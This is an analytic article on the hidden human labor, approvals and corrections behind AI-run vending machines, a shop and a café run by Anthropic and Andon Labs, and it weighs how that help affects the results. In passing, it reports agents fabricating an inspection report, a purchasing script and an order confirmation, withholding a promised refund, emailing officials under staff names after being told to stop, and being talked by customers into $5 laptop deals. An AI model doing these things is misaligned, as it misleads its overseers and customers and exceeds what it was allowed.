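# Hidden human labor and intervention in AI-run vending and shop trials

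## The trials and the people behind them

Since early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs have been testing whether an AI model can run a small business. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplied the first office and customers. Andon Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI systems for safety, built the machines and the software. The tests began with a small fridge of snacks at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs later installed vending machines at other companies, and in 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In all of these places an AI model chooses the goods, sets the prices and deals with customers, while people carry the goods in. In the office trials, people also placed the orders, stopped some bad deals and rewrote the software when the business went badly.

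That human work raises two separate questions: whether the business would make money if it had to pay for all the labor it used, and how much of the deciding the AI did. An AI shopkeeper could make every decision well and still lose money once it had to pay someone to deliver the soft drinks. A vending machine could also show a profit mainly because a person kept refusing to place the AI's worst orders.

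In *Project Vend*, published on 27 June 2025, Anthropic argued that the economic usefulness of AI models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention. On that reasoning, the trials' results should include the amount of human intervention as well as the sales figures.

### Agents, scaffolding and Vending-Bench

A large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude, only produces text, so it needs a program around it to run a shop. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, describe an agent as a program that lets such a model act by itself to complete a task. In its simplest form, the program is a loop. It gives the model the task and the recent history, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to send an email or check the bank balance. The program carries out the request, adds the result to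 the history and repeats the cycle. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for weeks also needs somewhere to keep notes.

Engineers call everything around the model its scaffolding: the written instructions, the tools, the stored notes and the software that connects them. People write most of it. Anthropic attributed many of the agent's mistakes in its first trial to a lack of scaffolding.

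Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in February 2025, simulates a vending business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate its machine. It finds suppliers by email, orders stock, sets prices and collects the cash, while other software simulates the suppliers and customers. The agent's score is its final net worth, which is its cash (including any still in the machine) plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer at the time, averaged about $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. The model's lowest score was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

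The main agent cannot physically handle the vending machine, so it sends instructions to a "sub-agent", a second program that stocks the machine and empties the cash box. Backlund and Petersson included the sub-agent to simulate the people or robots a digital agent would depend on. Physical labor in the simulation is always available and, since they list no wage for the sub-agent, apparently free.

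Andon Labs has since extended the simulation to a full year in Vending-Bench 2. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent benchmark, lists simulated businesses that researchers now use for similar tests, including online stores and a supermarket.

### Office vending machines, 2025

The step from simulation to reality was quick. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Backlund recalled taking almost exactly the same code and swapping out the simulated parts, and Petersson put the work at about three days. The result was phase one of Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop at Anthropic for about a month in the spring of 2025. (Petersson remembered the model as Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic's report from the time has 3.7 and is the better source.)

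The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the workplace messaging service Slack. Its email tool could not send real mail. The messages went to Andon Labs, which provided the physical labor and also acted as the wholesaler, though the agent had no indication that the wholesaler was Andon Labs.

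Claudius lost money. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of metal cubes, which were popular among the staff, and offered them for less than it had paid. It also gave discount codes to almost anyone who pressed for one. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, although it thought most of the failures had plausible fixes.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) put total sales at more than $14,000, or roughly $2,000 a machine, with over 500 users and six models. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team." The seven very probably include Anthropic's own machine, since the transcripts feature the same business name and the same kind of AI "CEO" that Anthropic later described.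 The August figures and Anthropic's should therefore not count as independent evidence.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published on 18 December 2025, covers phase two, which had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. In this phase the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had better research tools, a customer database, a second agent above it as chief executive and a third that designed merchandise. Across all locations combined, weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated" as the phase went on. This was a clear improvement on phase one, but its cause is harder to identify because the operators changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no clean break between the phases. It also conceded, half in jest, that the business could not yet reliably make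 a profit on even its most popular items.

A harsher test took place in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Anthropic had noticed that its staff were tiring of playing tricks on Claudius, so it handed the agent to the newspaper's reporters, who tried the setups from both phases. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that the reporters talked Claudius into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

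Anthropic has since replaced the Sonnet models of 2025, and Backlund told Latent Space that with a later Sonnet model Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low. The 2025 results reflect what those particular models did with the help they had, so they are a poor guide to what a current model would earn from the same fridge.

### A shop and a café, 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent named Luna. According to SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna a budget of up to $100,000, and told it to turn a profit, although the founders did not expect the shop to make much money. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, wrote that about $60,000 of the money remained by September.

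Andon Café in Stockholm also opened in mid-April, with an agent named Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. On these figures, neither business was covering its costs, though a few weeks or months is a short time for any new shop.

Andon Labs nonetheless announced in September 2026 that it would open the platform behind its businesses, under the name Pion, to people on a waiting list.

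### Operators, customers and hired workers

Operators are the Andon Labs and Anthropic staff who set up and supervised the trials. Customers bought things or tried to get them for free. The shop and the café added hired workers, who take day-to-day direction from the agent. At Andon Market, they greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna selected these workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna dismissed one of them in August 2026.

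These roles overlap somewhat. Anthropic's customers were colleagues of the operators, and some of them sometimes did an operator's work, such as warning the agent that a contract it was about to make would be illegal. Two Anthropic employees stocked the machines in their own offices and presumably bought snacks from them too. The distinction is still useful because an ordinary vending company can expect some help from its customers and has to pay its workers, but it has nobody like the operators, who were there to fix the AI manager.

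### Five kinds of human work

Sorting the work by what it did for the business helps, because an hour of some kinds of work is worth more than an hour of others.

Physical work is anything that requires a body, such as restocking, delivery or inspecting the machine. In phase one, Andon Labs employees occasionally came to Anthropic's office to restock the shop, and the agent's instructions mentioned an hourly fee for such labor. Human managers often delegate this work too, so it does little to weaken the claim that the agent ran the business, but it is still a cost.

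Executing and approving purchases is different because the person who pays can also refuse. Andon Labs described an incident in which pranksters copied the Slack profile of one of its employees and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody ordered the laptops, since a human still had to complete the purchase. That safeguard took very little labor, and without it the business could have lost the price of the laptops.

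A correction is a human message or act during trading that changes what the agent was about to do or undoes what it has done. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 once declared a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It canceled orders from the promotion only after someone asked whether this was financially viable and it wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. It had calculated that it owed goods worth about $493,000 against revenue of $40. That sum should not be counted as a loss the correction prevented, because a person would still have had to buy the truck.

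Resets repair the agent's stored state, meaning its memory, its records or its understanding of who holds which role. During phase two, Claudius held a vote on a name for the new chief executive agent, became confused about what the vote was for, and announced that an Anthropic employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. In Anthropic's account, the overseers "had to wrest control back" and install the AI chief executive they had planned. Petersson instead remembered Mihir resigning after a day, but in both accounts a person had to correct the mistake.

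Rebuilds are changes the operators made to the model, the instructions or the tools. Claudius had sold goods below cost in phase one, so for phase two the operators changed its inventory system to show what it had paid for each item. They also told it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counted among the most effective changes. Of the kinds of human work in the trials, this skilled work probably matters most for judging the improvement between the phases. It is also the easiest to overlook, because the agent afterwards appears to have become better at its job by itself.

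### Disclosed, and then left out

Very little of this labor is secret. Anthropic printed the agent's instructions near the top of its June 2025 report, including the line that "the kind humans at Andon Labs" can restock and inspect the machine. Two months later, Andon Labs disclosed that it regularly intervened. In December, Anthropic wrote that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support" to stack shelves and resolve problems with customers, and it thanked by name the people who had filled the fridges.

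The work is hidden in a weaker sense when others leave it out of one-sentence summaries. In the June 2026 Fortune article *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) described the premise of the first machine as letting an agent run a business "entirely on its own, with no human input". The agent's own instructions show that this is wrong. Petersson also recalled in the article that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and said he doubted humans could do much better. The article gives no sales or labor figures with the remark, which is more positive than what Anthropic had written in December.

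Further down, Lichtenberg is more careful. The article reports Petersson's claim that the businesses have no human "decision-makers" and explains that people still do the physical tasks. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* makes a similar claim, opening with full shelves, staff on shift and the line "No human made those decisions." This claim is narrower than "no human input", and it may be true of many of Luna's choices about stock and shifts. It fits the office machines of 2025 poorly, because a person decided whether each purchase went through and other people decided when an agent had gone wrong enough for them to step in.

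The operators' own reports only partly correct the headline. They show that people helped substantially, but none of the three reports from 2025 gives the total hours people worked or a full list of their interventions, so readers cannot quantify that help.

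## Restocking, delivery and other physical work

Claudius could not handle physical goods, so people moved every item it sold. Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business* gives the transcript of a short Anthropic video about the project. The video follows an order of Swedish candy. A customer asks for the candy on Slack. Claudius searches for it, emails wholesalers, sets a price and places the order once the customer agrees. The wholesaler ships the candy to "some location". Claudius then asks Andon Labs for physical help, and someone from Andon Labs picks up the candy, brings it to Anthropic's office and loads it into the machine. Claudius tells the customer that the order is ready, and the customer collects the candy and pays.

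The video simplifies the buying, since Andon Labs itself acted as the wholesaler in phase one, but its account of the handling is probably about right. Some goods also had to go into storage first. Claudius's instructions listed a storage address as well as the machine's, and gave capacities of about 10 products per slot in the machine and about 30 of each product in storage. A person would therefore have put a large delivery into storage and restocked from it whenever a slot ran low.

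The sub-agent in Vending-Bench also set prices and counted stock, according to Backlund and Petersson. In the real office, Claudius changed prices itself through the checkout system, and customers paid electronically, so there was no cash to collect. People only had to do the stocking and counting.

The AI agent running the Wall Street Journal newsroom's machine in late 2025 relied on a person to count its stock. Joanna Stern, the Journal reporter who looked after the machine, described it in an article that To Vima republished as a cabinet with a large fridge attached and a touch screen for payment, but no sensors, door locks or robotics. Stern received the deliveries, loaded the chips and soda, and logged what was inside. If Stern had miscounted, the agent would have reordered based on the wrong number, because nothing in the machine could detect the error.

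Special orders took more handling than snacks, since each one belonged to a particular customer. Backlund told Latent Space that the founders had not designed the first shop for special orders. They expected Claudius to study sales and adjust its range of snacks, but customers mostly wanted it to find odd items. Andon Labs later built a larger version with shelves and drawers for these orders. Customers could presumably collect their own parcels from the drawers, but somebody still had to put each parcel in the right one. The newsroom also returned a PlayStation 5 that Claudius had bought and then given away. Stern does not mention whether the refund reached the shop's account.

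There is less evidence of inspection, the other physical task that the phase one instructions mention. In one test, Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, for its latest monthly safety inspection report. No such report existed, so the agent invented one. According to Andon Labs, the fake report included an inspection date, a finding of no fire hazards and a repair to some worn cabinet hinges. An estimate of people's physical work based on an agent's own notes could therefore include visits that never happened.

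### The hourly fee

Under the instructions that Anthropic published, Claudius was supposed to pay Andon Labs an hourly fee for physical labor but could "ask questions for free." The published text has a placeholder, `${ANDON_FEE}`, in place of the amount.

Neither company's 2025 reports fill that gap. They also give no total of hours worked, so readers could not calculate the shop's bill even if they knew the rate. Anthropic published a graph of Claudius's net value over time but did not say whether the fee had been deducted. Andon Labs was no more specific in its August report on its seven machines, writing that at an agent's request it "may help with ordering and physical tasks, such as restocking, for a fee." By then the paid service apparently covered ordering as well as physical work.

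The published material does not establish whether Andon Labs deducted a realistic fee for restocking in phase one. If it did, the loss on the graph already includes that labor, and subtracting a wage would count it twice. If the fee was nominal, or existed only in the prompt, the shop did worse than the graph shows.

Claudius was also subsidized by being able to ask people questions for free. If it asked what was left in the fridge, someone might have to take the time to check. It could also ask the people who had built the shop for business advice, which an ordinary vending operator would have to do without or pay a consultant to provide.

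The fee was not a market price either, because Claudius had nobody else to hire. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that after several customers complained about unfulfilled orders, Claudius wrote to Andon Labs' management about the "concerning behavior" of an employee who was meant to be helping, and threatened to find another provider. In the video, Backlund remembers the complaint as being about slow responses. Anthropic's account of the same episode begins with Claudius imagining a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. Given how confused Claudius was, its complaint is poor evidence that the restocking was slow. It also could not have acted on its threat, because its emails reached only Andon Labs.

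It is also unclear who decided when visits took place. Anthropic listed the timing of restocking among Claudius's decisions and gave it a tool for requesting labor. But Anthropic also wrote in the same report that Andon Labs employees came to the office "periodically", which could mean they came on request or as a routine. If it was a routine, people were making one of the decisions that Anthropic credited to the agent.

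Deciding when to send a worker can be worth a good deal of money, as the simulated business in *AutoVend* shows. Its agents run 20 machines and pay 35 yuan for each machine a worker visits on a given day, regardless of how much the worker does there. In one run, an agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent a worker to a campus machine two days in a row. The machine earned 5.14 yuan of gross profit between the visits, and the worker added four items on the second day. Waiting too long also costs money. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted very little stock, but its machines were empty on about a quarter of all machine-days, sometimes while suitable products were in the warehouse. The researchers chose the 35-yuan fee, so it doesn't show what Andon Labs should have charged, but it means the agent has to weigh each visit against the sales it would bring. Claudius faced that choice only if it was actually charged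 a fee large enough to matter.

### Other offices and a laser etching machine

Phase two spread the physical work among more people. In its December 2025 report, Anthropic credited Andon Labs with keeping "our fridges and shelves stocked" and thanked Keir Bradwell and Allison Lattanzio for "doing the same in their respective offices". Anthropic did not name either person's office, but most likely Andon Labs stocked the two San Francisco machines while Bradwell and Lattanzio stocked those in New York and London.

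Nothing in the report indicates that the shop paid Bradwell or Lattanzio. If it did not, the accounts may mix labor that Andon Labs billed by the hour with labor that Anthropic's payroll covered. Anthropic published only combined profits for all the locations, so readers cannot check whether an office with free restocking looked more profitable than one without.

Tungsten cubes had caused Claudius's worst losses. Lewis-Kraus reports that an accidental fire sale of cubes cut its net worth by 17 percent on a single day in April 2025. In phase two, the merchandise agent, Clothius, made a profit on some types of cube, but new equipment helped. Anthropic noted that making a profit became "markedly easier" once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes in-house.

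So Andon Labs paid for the machine, at least at first. Anthropic did not give its price or explain whether the shop repaid any of it, through a charge per cube for example. It also left out who operated the machine and for how long. Without such a charge, the margin on an etched cube is too high, because the cost of etching has moved from the shop's accounts to Andon Labs'. The full profit on one cube would be

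price − recorded cost − E/N − (w × t)

where E is the cost of the machine, N the number of cubes it etches over its working life, w the operator's hourly wage and t the hours spent on each cube. With invented numbers, a cube that sells for $100 and has a recorded cost of $80 shows a margin of 20 percent. Suppose the machine cost $3,000 and etches 300 cubes, which adds $10 to each, and that a person earning $20 an hour spends 15 minutes on each cube, which adds another $5. The margin falls to 5 percent. If Andon Labs also used the machine for other products, the share per cube would be smaller.

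A simpler correction would be to charge the shop a commercial engraver's price, which already includes equipment and labor. A quote would have been easy to get at the time.

Anthropic also did not say whether an agent had proposed buying the machine. Clothius deserves credit for a good investment if it noticed that outside engraving was reducing its margin and asked for an etcher. But if someone at Andon Labs had the idea, the better margin in the results came from a person's decision, one of the more useful business decisions of phase two.

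### Whether physical work counts against the agent

There is a good argument that relying on people for physical work should not lower anyone's opinion of the agent as a manager. The owner of a chain of vending machines usually pays people to fill them, and those people don't run the company. Anthropic described the premise of its experiment as humans "instructed about what to order and stock by an AI system", and after phase one it raised the prospect of AI middle managers, whose job would be to direct other people's work. Petersson's claim in Lichtenberg's article that the later businesses have no human "decision-makers" also rests on the distinction between making decisions and carrying them out.

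Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that when an agent is tested on a long, messy task in the real world, people should be free to clear away obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. They include Project Vend among their examples of such trials. In their own trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, but people had to step in five times. The researchers attributed four of these interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash, and held only one against the agent, which had lost track of some login details. By that standard, a vending agent's inability to do physical work should not count against its management, although the shop should still pay for that work.

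The argument depends on the helpers having only followed instructions, but they were unusually well placed to do more. Andon Labs had built the machines, and in August 2025 its staff could still monitor almost every customer interaction by hand, so a person bringing a delivery might well have known what Claudius had promised and to whom. The staff also wanted the experiment to work, or at least to produce interesting failures. The Anthropic volunteers were not typical restockers either. A Keir Bradwell, presumably the same one, co-wrote a 2026 Anthropic study of an AI model's cybersecurity abilities, which Kapoor and colleagues cite. A contractor who fills forty machines a day has less reason to question whether an order makes sense, and less chance of getting an answer.

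A human helper who quietly improves an instruction instead of just carrying it out can hide an agent's mistakes. In *AutoVend*, an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash gave four instructions to load four units of a product when only three were left in the warehouse, and the simulator rejected every instruction. The agent then sent the three units to one machine, but five days later it issued the same impossible instructions again. A helpful person in a real storeroom would probably have loaded the three units without mentioning the shortage, and nobody would have learned that the agent kept losing track of its stock.

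The helper could also have loaded the three units and told the agent that the fourth was missing, as a good employee would tell a human manager. The agent would still have to decide how to respond, so its next order would remain a fair test of its judgment. If the helper says nothing, the result of the human's judgment looks like the result of the agent's.

How often this happened in the office trials is unknown, but some details suggest that the helpers did not secretly improve on Claudius's instructions. When Lewis-Kraus visited Anthropic in May 2025, the fridge held Japanese cider and a bag of rotting potatoes, and the supply of a popular biscuit was unreliable. Claudius also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where it was free, even after a customer pointed this out. Anyone restocking the shop could have thrown away the potatoes or left the Coke in storage.

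Stern's machine is slight evidence of the opposite. It had no lock and relied on customers' honesty, but Stern bolted a makeshift security camera to the top. The article does not mention Claudius asking for the camera. If it was Stern's idea, the agent got better protection against theft than it had arranged for itself.

These examples are a biased sample, because visitors can see mistakes that nobody fixed, such as the potatoes left in place, but not those that someone fixed before the items reached the fridge. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers record when, why and how people step in. A restocker could do this with as little as one line per visit, giving the agent's instruction, what the restocker did and how long it took. Such a log would have shown how often the helpers departed from their instructions and how many hours they worked, which the shop's accounts leave out.

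## Ordering, paying and approving

In the 2025 office trials, the vending agents chose and requested the goods, and a person, usually at Andon Labs, bought them. A restocker could have declined to stock a bad purchase, but by then someone had already paid for it.

| Stage | What the agent did | What a person did |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Searched the web for the item and its price | Nothing |
| Request | Wrote to a supplier or asked for a purchase | Read the message |
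| Purchase | Waited | Bought the item or declined to |
| Ledger | Checked its balance | Ran the database that held the balance |
| Payment | Quoted a price and told the customer how to pay | The customer paid |
| Refund | Agreed to it | Andon Labs staff paid it by hand |

### From request to refund

Claudius needed little help with research. Anthropic reported that in phase one, Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when a customer asked for Chocomel, a brand of chocolate milk. It could not write to either seller because all its emails went to Andon Labs. When Claudius placed an order with a supplier, someone at Andon Labs read it, presumably bought the goods from a real seller, and charged Claudius for them.

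Anthropic did not publish what Andon Labs charged Claudius or how it set the price. If Andon Labs passed on the retail price, Claudius was trying to make a profit on goods that its customers could buy online for what it had paid. If Andon Labs did not charge for shipping or the time spent shopping, it was subsidizing Claudius. A real wholesaler might also have insisted on a minimum order or tried to overcharge. The first version of Vending-Bench did not test dealing with such suppliers either. In August 2025 Petersson said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview with both founders, that Andon Labs had not told its simulated suppliers to be difficult.

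For phase two, Claudius got a web browser and could check suppliers' prices and delivery times itself. Anthropic still withheld a payment interface, to ensure that it "always checked with a human before making purchases". Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent could probably get through an Amazon checkout if Andon Labs built some tools for it, such as help with two-factor login, but the founders wanted the models to improve before they allowed it.

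By the standard of Kapoor and colleagues, a person who types in card details is only removing an obstacle, since the trial was not testing whether Claudius could fill in a form. Considering whether the purchase is sensible, however, is part of the job under test.

Buying also took more human work than the single click one agent described. In an exchange that Andon Labs published, Backlund asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. The agent described a script that logged in to the company's account, filled the cart and stopped at the last page, so that the human reviewer "only has to click one button". The agent had invented the script. After Backlund pressed it several times and threatened to replace its model, it offered to stop filling carts in advance, but still didn't admit that it had never filled any. It then asked for a card holder to click "Place Your Order" on a $299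 Apple Watch. With no script to prepare the cart, the card holder presumably also had to find the watch, enter the address and choose the delivery.

Agents could also be wrong about whether an order existed. Backlund recalled one that told a customer an order was on its way before contacting the supplier. When Andon Labs asked for the order confirmation, the agent emailed itself a fake one and forwarded it. The buyers' purchase history would therefore be a much better record of the shop's orders than the agent's notes.

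Backlund said in the same interview that the agent's bank account was an entry in Andon Labs' own database. Customers' payments appeared there as a balance, while the real money was elsewhere. The software stopped the agent from spending more than its balance, but did not prevent unwise purchases. Petersson described an agent that had roughly $1,600 and tried to buy five items at about $500 each. The purchase failed with an error, so the agent bought three, which left it with about $100.

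A cash balance can also make a shop look healthier than it is, because it leaves out what the shop owes. For example, one agent sold store credit for a fiftieth of its face value during its Happy Hour, which would have raised the balance. The 2025 reports include graphs of net value and profit but no ledger entries, so readers cannot check which costs Andon Labs charged to the shop.

The founders gave Claudius a Venmo account once people began requesting special orders. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic did not say who noticed the error or how long it lasted. In phase two, Claudius could create payment links and collect the money before ordering. Anthropic added the links to protect against customers who might not pay, but they must also have made the human buyer's decision easier, because once a customer has paid, the buyer mainly has to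 check that the price covers the cost.

Refunds went through Andon Labs' staff, which caused trouble when the staff were busy. In one deployment, customers were asking for refunds and nobody at Andon Labs had replied for a little over 30 minutes, by the agent's count. The chief executive agent wrote pages of capital letters about an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE CRISIS" and created many notes and tasks that Andon Labs called practically meaningless. The agents also created much of the refund work. Anthropic had introduced a chief executive agent partly to stop Claudius from giving away so much. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds.

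Paying refunds by hand may also have hidden an agent's failure to pay refunds it had promised, a fault that appeared later in simulation. Petersson and Backlund told Latent Space about a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund for a faulty product but never paid it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". The office agents of 2025 erred towards generosity, so this was probably not a problem at the time. But customers in the office could always turn to a person at Andon Labs, so the shop's record of paying refunds is weak evidence of the agent's own reliability.

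### What people blocked and what they let through

The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked the founders where they would put a human reviewer if they could have only one or two. Backlund's first answer was "Sending an email", which was how the agents placed orders. He would also check the deals agents tried to make, because the models were bad at budgeting and tended to spend whatever they had.

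Backlund said that in practice Andon Labs was always involved when an agent wanted to make a big purchase, but was "very, like, lenient" and let the agents buy things unless customers had "severely jailbroken" them, meaning that they had talked the agents out of following their instructions. His example was a 10-inch titanium cube for $6,000, which he seems to have made up rather than taken from an order that Andon Labs refused. He did not say what counted as a big purchase.

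There are few documented cases of human reviewers blocking an agent's actions. In one, a customer who claimed to have a budget of $1 million asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about licensing some. Andon Labs reported that the email failed human review and was not sent. The email only requested a consultation, so blocking it probably spared the company some embarrassment rather than a financial loss.

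The incident also shows that the setup had changed since phase one. By the summer of 2025, an agent could apparently write to outsiders if a person approved the message first. Andon Labs controlled outside messages less strictly, or less successfully, at its Stockholm café. The agent there emailed the alcohol licensing department under employees' names and did it again after staff told it to stop, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

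More money was at stake in the $5 MacBook deal, which also got no further than the human purchasing step. Andon Labs did not say whether someone refused the order or the deal failed before anyone had to decide. It said it would keep a person involved in "high-stakes tool calls" until it was certain that the models and its own controls could withstand such attempts.

Andon Labs blocked some replies to see what the agent would do next, not because it had judged them bad. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the company had begun to experiment with methods from AI control, a branch of safety research on how to use models that might misbehave. In other experiments, a more trusted model edited the agent's replies before customers saw them. A count of all blocked messages would include the blocking experiments and make the agents look worse than they were.

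Plenty of poor purchases went through. Nobody seems to have stopped the agent that spent $1,500 of its last $1,600. Andon Labs was the wholesaler in phase one, so its staff must have seen Claudius's order for a large batch of metal cubes, and they supplied it. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, Claudius approved the purchase of the PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine. All of them arrived, and Claudius gave them away. Stern's article in To Vima does not identify who placed the orders, but a person probably placed them, since neither trial setup let Claudius pay for anything itself. Claudius also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes, which Stern does not list among the deliveries. Either somebody refused to order them or nobody took up the offer.

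Letting foolish orders through was reasonable for an experiment, because operators who refused them all would have learned little about how the agents ran a business. It also makes the published losses a more credible measure of the agents' ordinary judgment. Andon Labs seems to have taken the same approach at the café, where the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026).

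### How an approval step changes the results

A lenient buyer of this kind removes the worst losses from the record and leaves the ordinary ones. Suppose that an agent proposes a series of orders, that order *i* would bring a profit or loss of x_i, and that the buyer lets it through with probability a_i. The expected result in the shop's accounts is

Σ a_i · x_i

while the result without the buyer would be

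Σ x_i

For most orders a_i is close to 1, so they contribute about the same to both sums. Almost all of the difference comes from a few orders with a very large negative x_i, which the buyer is likely to stop.

In an invented example, 90 of 100 orders earn $5 each, nine lose $20 each and one would lose $3,000. If a human buyer stops only the $3,000 order, the shop makes a profit of $270. Without the buyer, it loses $2,730. Someone who saw only the modest profit and nine small losses in the accounts would reasonably conclude that small mistakes are the agent's main weakness. If the shop had started with $1,000, the $3,000 loss would also have put it out of business and ended its profit from later orders.

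The published results of 2025 therefore understate the risk of running these agents without a human buyer. This affects the best result of phase two, the near disappearance of weeks with a negative profit margin. Weekly margins are a fair measure of how the agents handled routine trade, which clearly improved. But the margins provide very little information about rare, ruinous orders, because a human buyer could stop them. Even without a buyer, a trial of a few months might be too short for such an order to occur.

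The approval step covered purchases and emails, but Claudius could change checkout prices, hand out discount codes and give things away without approval. This is probably part of why so many of the known failures of 2025 involved selling too cheaply, though the agents were also bad at refusing discounts. Someone who read Claudius's order for metal cubes would have seen a request for a popular product. The error was in the prices Claudius had quoted to customers on Slack, which that person had no particular reason to look up.

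Many companies require a shop manager to get a signature for anything above a certain amount, and nobody concludes that the manager does not run the shop. For routine purchases, the fair comparison for an AI agent is therefore a human manager under the same spending limit. But approval matters more when the manager often proposes something disastrous. Most human managers would never agree to sell new laptops for $5, so a rule requiring approval for such sales would do little for their employers. Andon Labs' agents needed that rule after only a few months of trading.

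Some of the blocked orders might also not have gone ahead even without the block. The customers at Anthropic knew it was an experiment, and some of their requests were jokes that they can hardly have expected anyone to fulfill. If the agent had held a real credit card, they might have been more careful, or a few might have tried harder to get their orders through.

In August 2025, Backlund of Andon Labs planned to replace the human buyer with a spending limit and see what happened. A limit of $200 an order would stop the $3,000 mistake in the example above, but it would still allow fifteen bad orders of $200 each, which would cost just as much. The limit would help researchers because the agent would make every decision below it, and anyone could see where it was set.

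### Clicking and judging

If the buyer orders whatever the agent requests, the AI makes the decision and the buyer does a few minutes of clerical work. But a buyer who considers each request and turns some down is managing the shop's purchases. When a request is sensible, the accounts look the same either way.

Research on a different kind of approval suggests that people check requests less carefully after seeing many of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session displayed a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers stopped it. About 17 percent stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5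 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Andon Labs' buyers probably did better than that, because they were spending their own company's money, while the testers had little to lose in an environment set up for the study. The buyers also must have handled far fewer requests a day than a programmer does. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the permission requests with an automated check, which is another reason not to apply the exact percentages to a snack shop.

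According to the same article, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must be a matter of taste, since a plan gives people more to disagree with, but it also suggests that approvers pay more attention when asked to consider a whole course of action. A shop's buyer who receives only a product link can do little except click, so each request could also include the item's cost, the price the agent had promised, the customer's name and the remaining balance.

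The simplest evidence that the human buyers exercised judgment would be how many requests they received and how many they refused. Anthropic published approximate figures of this kind for the AI chief executive, which denied over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs gave equivalent figures for the human buyers.

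A refusal rate would still be hard to interpret by itself. A buyer who turns down 2 percent of requests could be checking them carefully and finding most of them sensible, or could be approving bad requests without paying attention. To tell which, the operators would need to know how many approved orders later lost money for reasons that were visible at the time of approval. It would also help to know how often the buyer changed an order, for instance by halving the quantity or choosing a cheaper seller, because a refusal rate leaves out those decisions.

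The operators could also have tested the buyers directly, as the coding study did, by slipping an obviously bad order among the real ones. They would have learned within days whether the buyers caught it, without waiting for an agent to make a serious mistake.

The founders' statements and the goods that reached the shelves suggest that the human buyers in 2025 made most ordinary purchases without questioning them and used their judgment only on extreme ones. If so, the agents deserve most of the credit and blame for what the shops stocked. It is unknown what the agents would have done if a single order could have bankrupted them.

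Andon Labs has since removed the human buyer from some purchases. By June 2026 the vending agents could buy from Amazon themselves, Backlund told Latent Space. In a recent case, the chief executive agent told Claudius not to buy something so that it could handle the purchase itself. Claudius had already started the checkout and completed the order before reading the message. The chief executive agent complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its instructions. To stop a purchase like this, an agent has to get a message to the buying agent before the checkout ends, whereas a human buyer in 2025 could simply not place the order.

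Backlund did not say whether the Amazon purchases have a spending limit. Andon Labs' internal office agent, Bengt, has none, though Petersson said staff monitored it closely. One of the podcast's hosts said the vending business was now profitable. Neither founder gave a figure, so it is impossible to compare the machines' results before and after the agents began paying for things themselves.

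## Corrections, resets and rebuilding by the operators

A human buyer could stop a bad purchase but not a bad price or discount. People usually corrected those by sending a message. Sometimes the operators also had to return an agent to its proper role, and during 2025 they rebuilt much of the software around the agents.

### The Happy Hour

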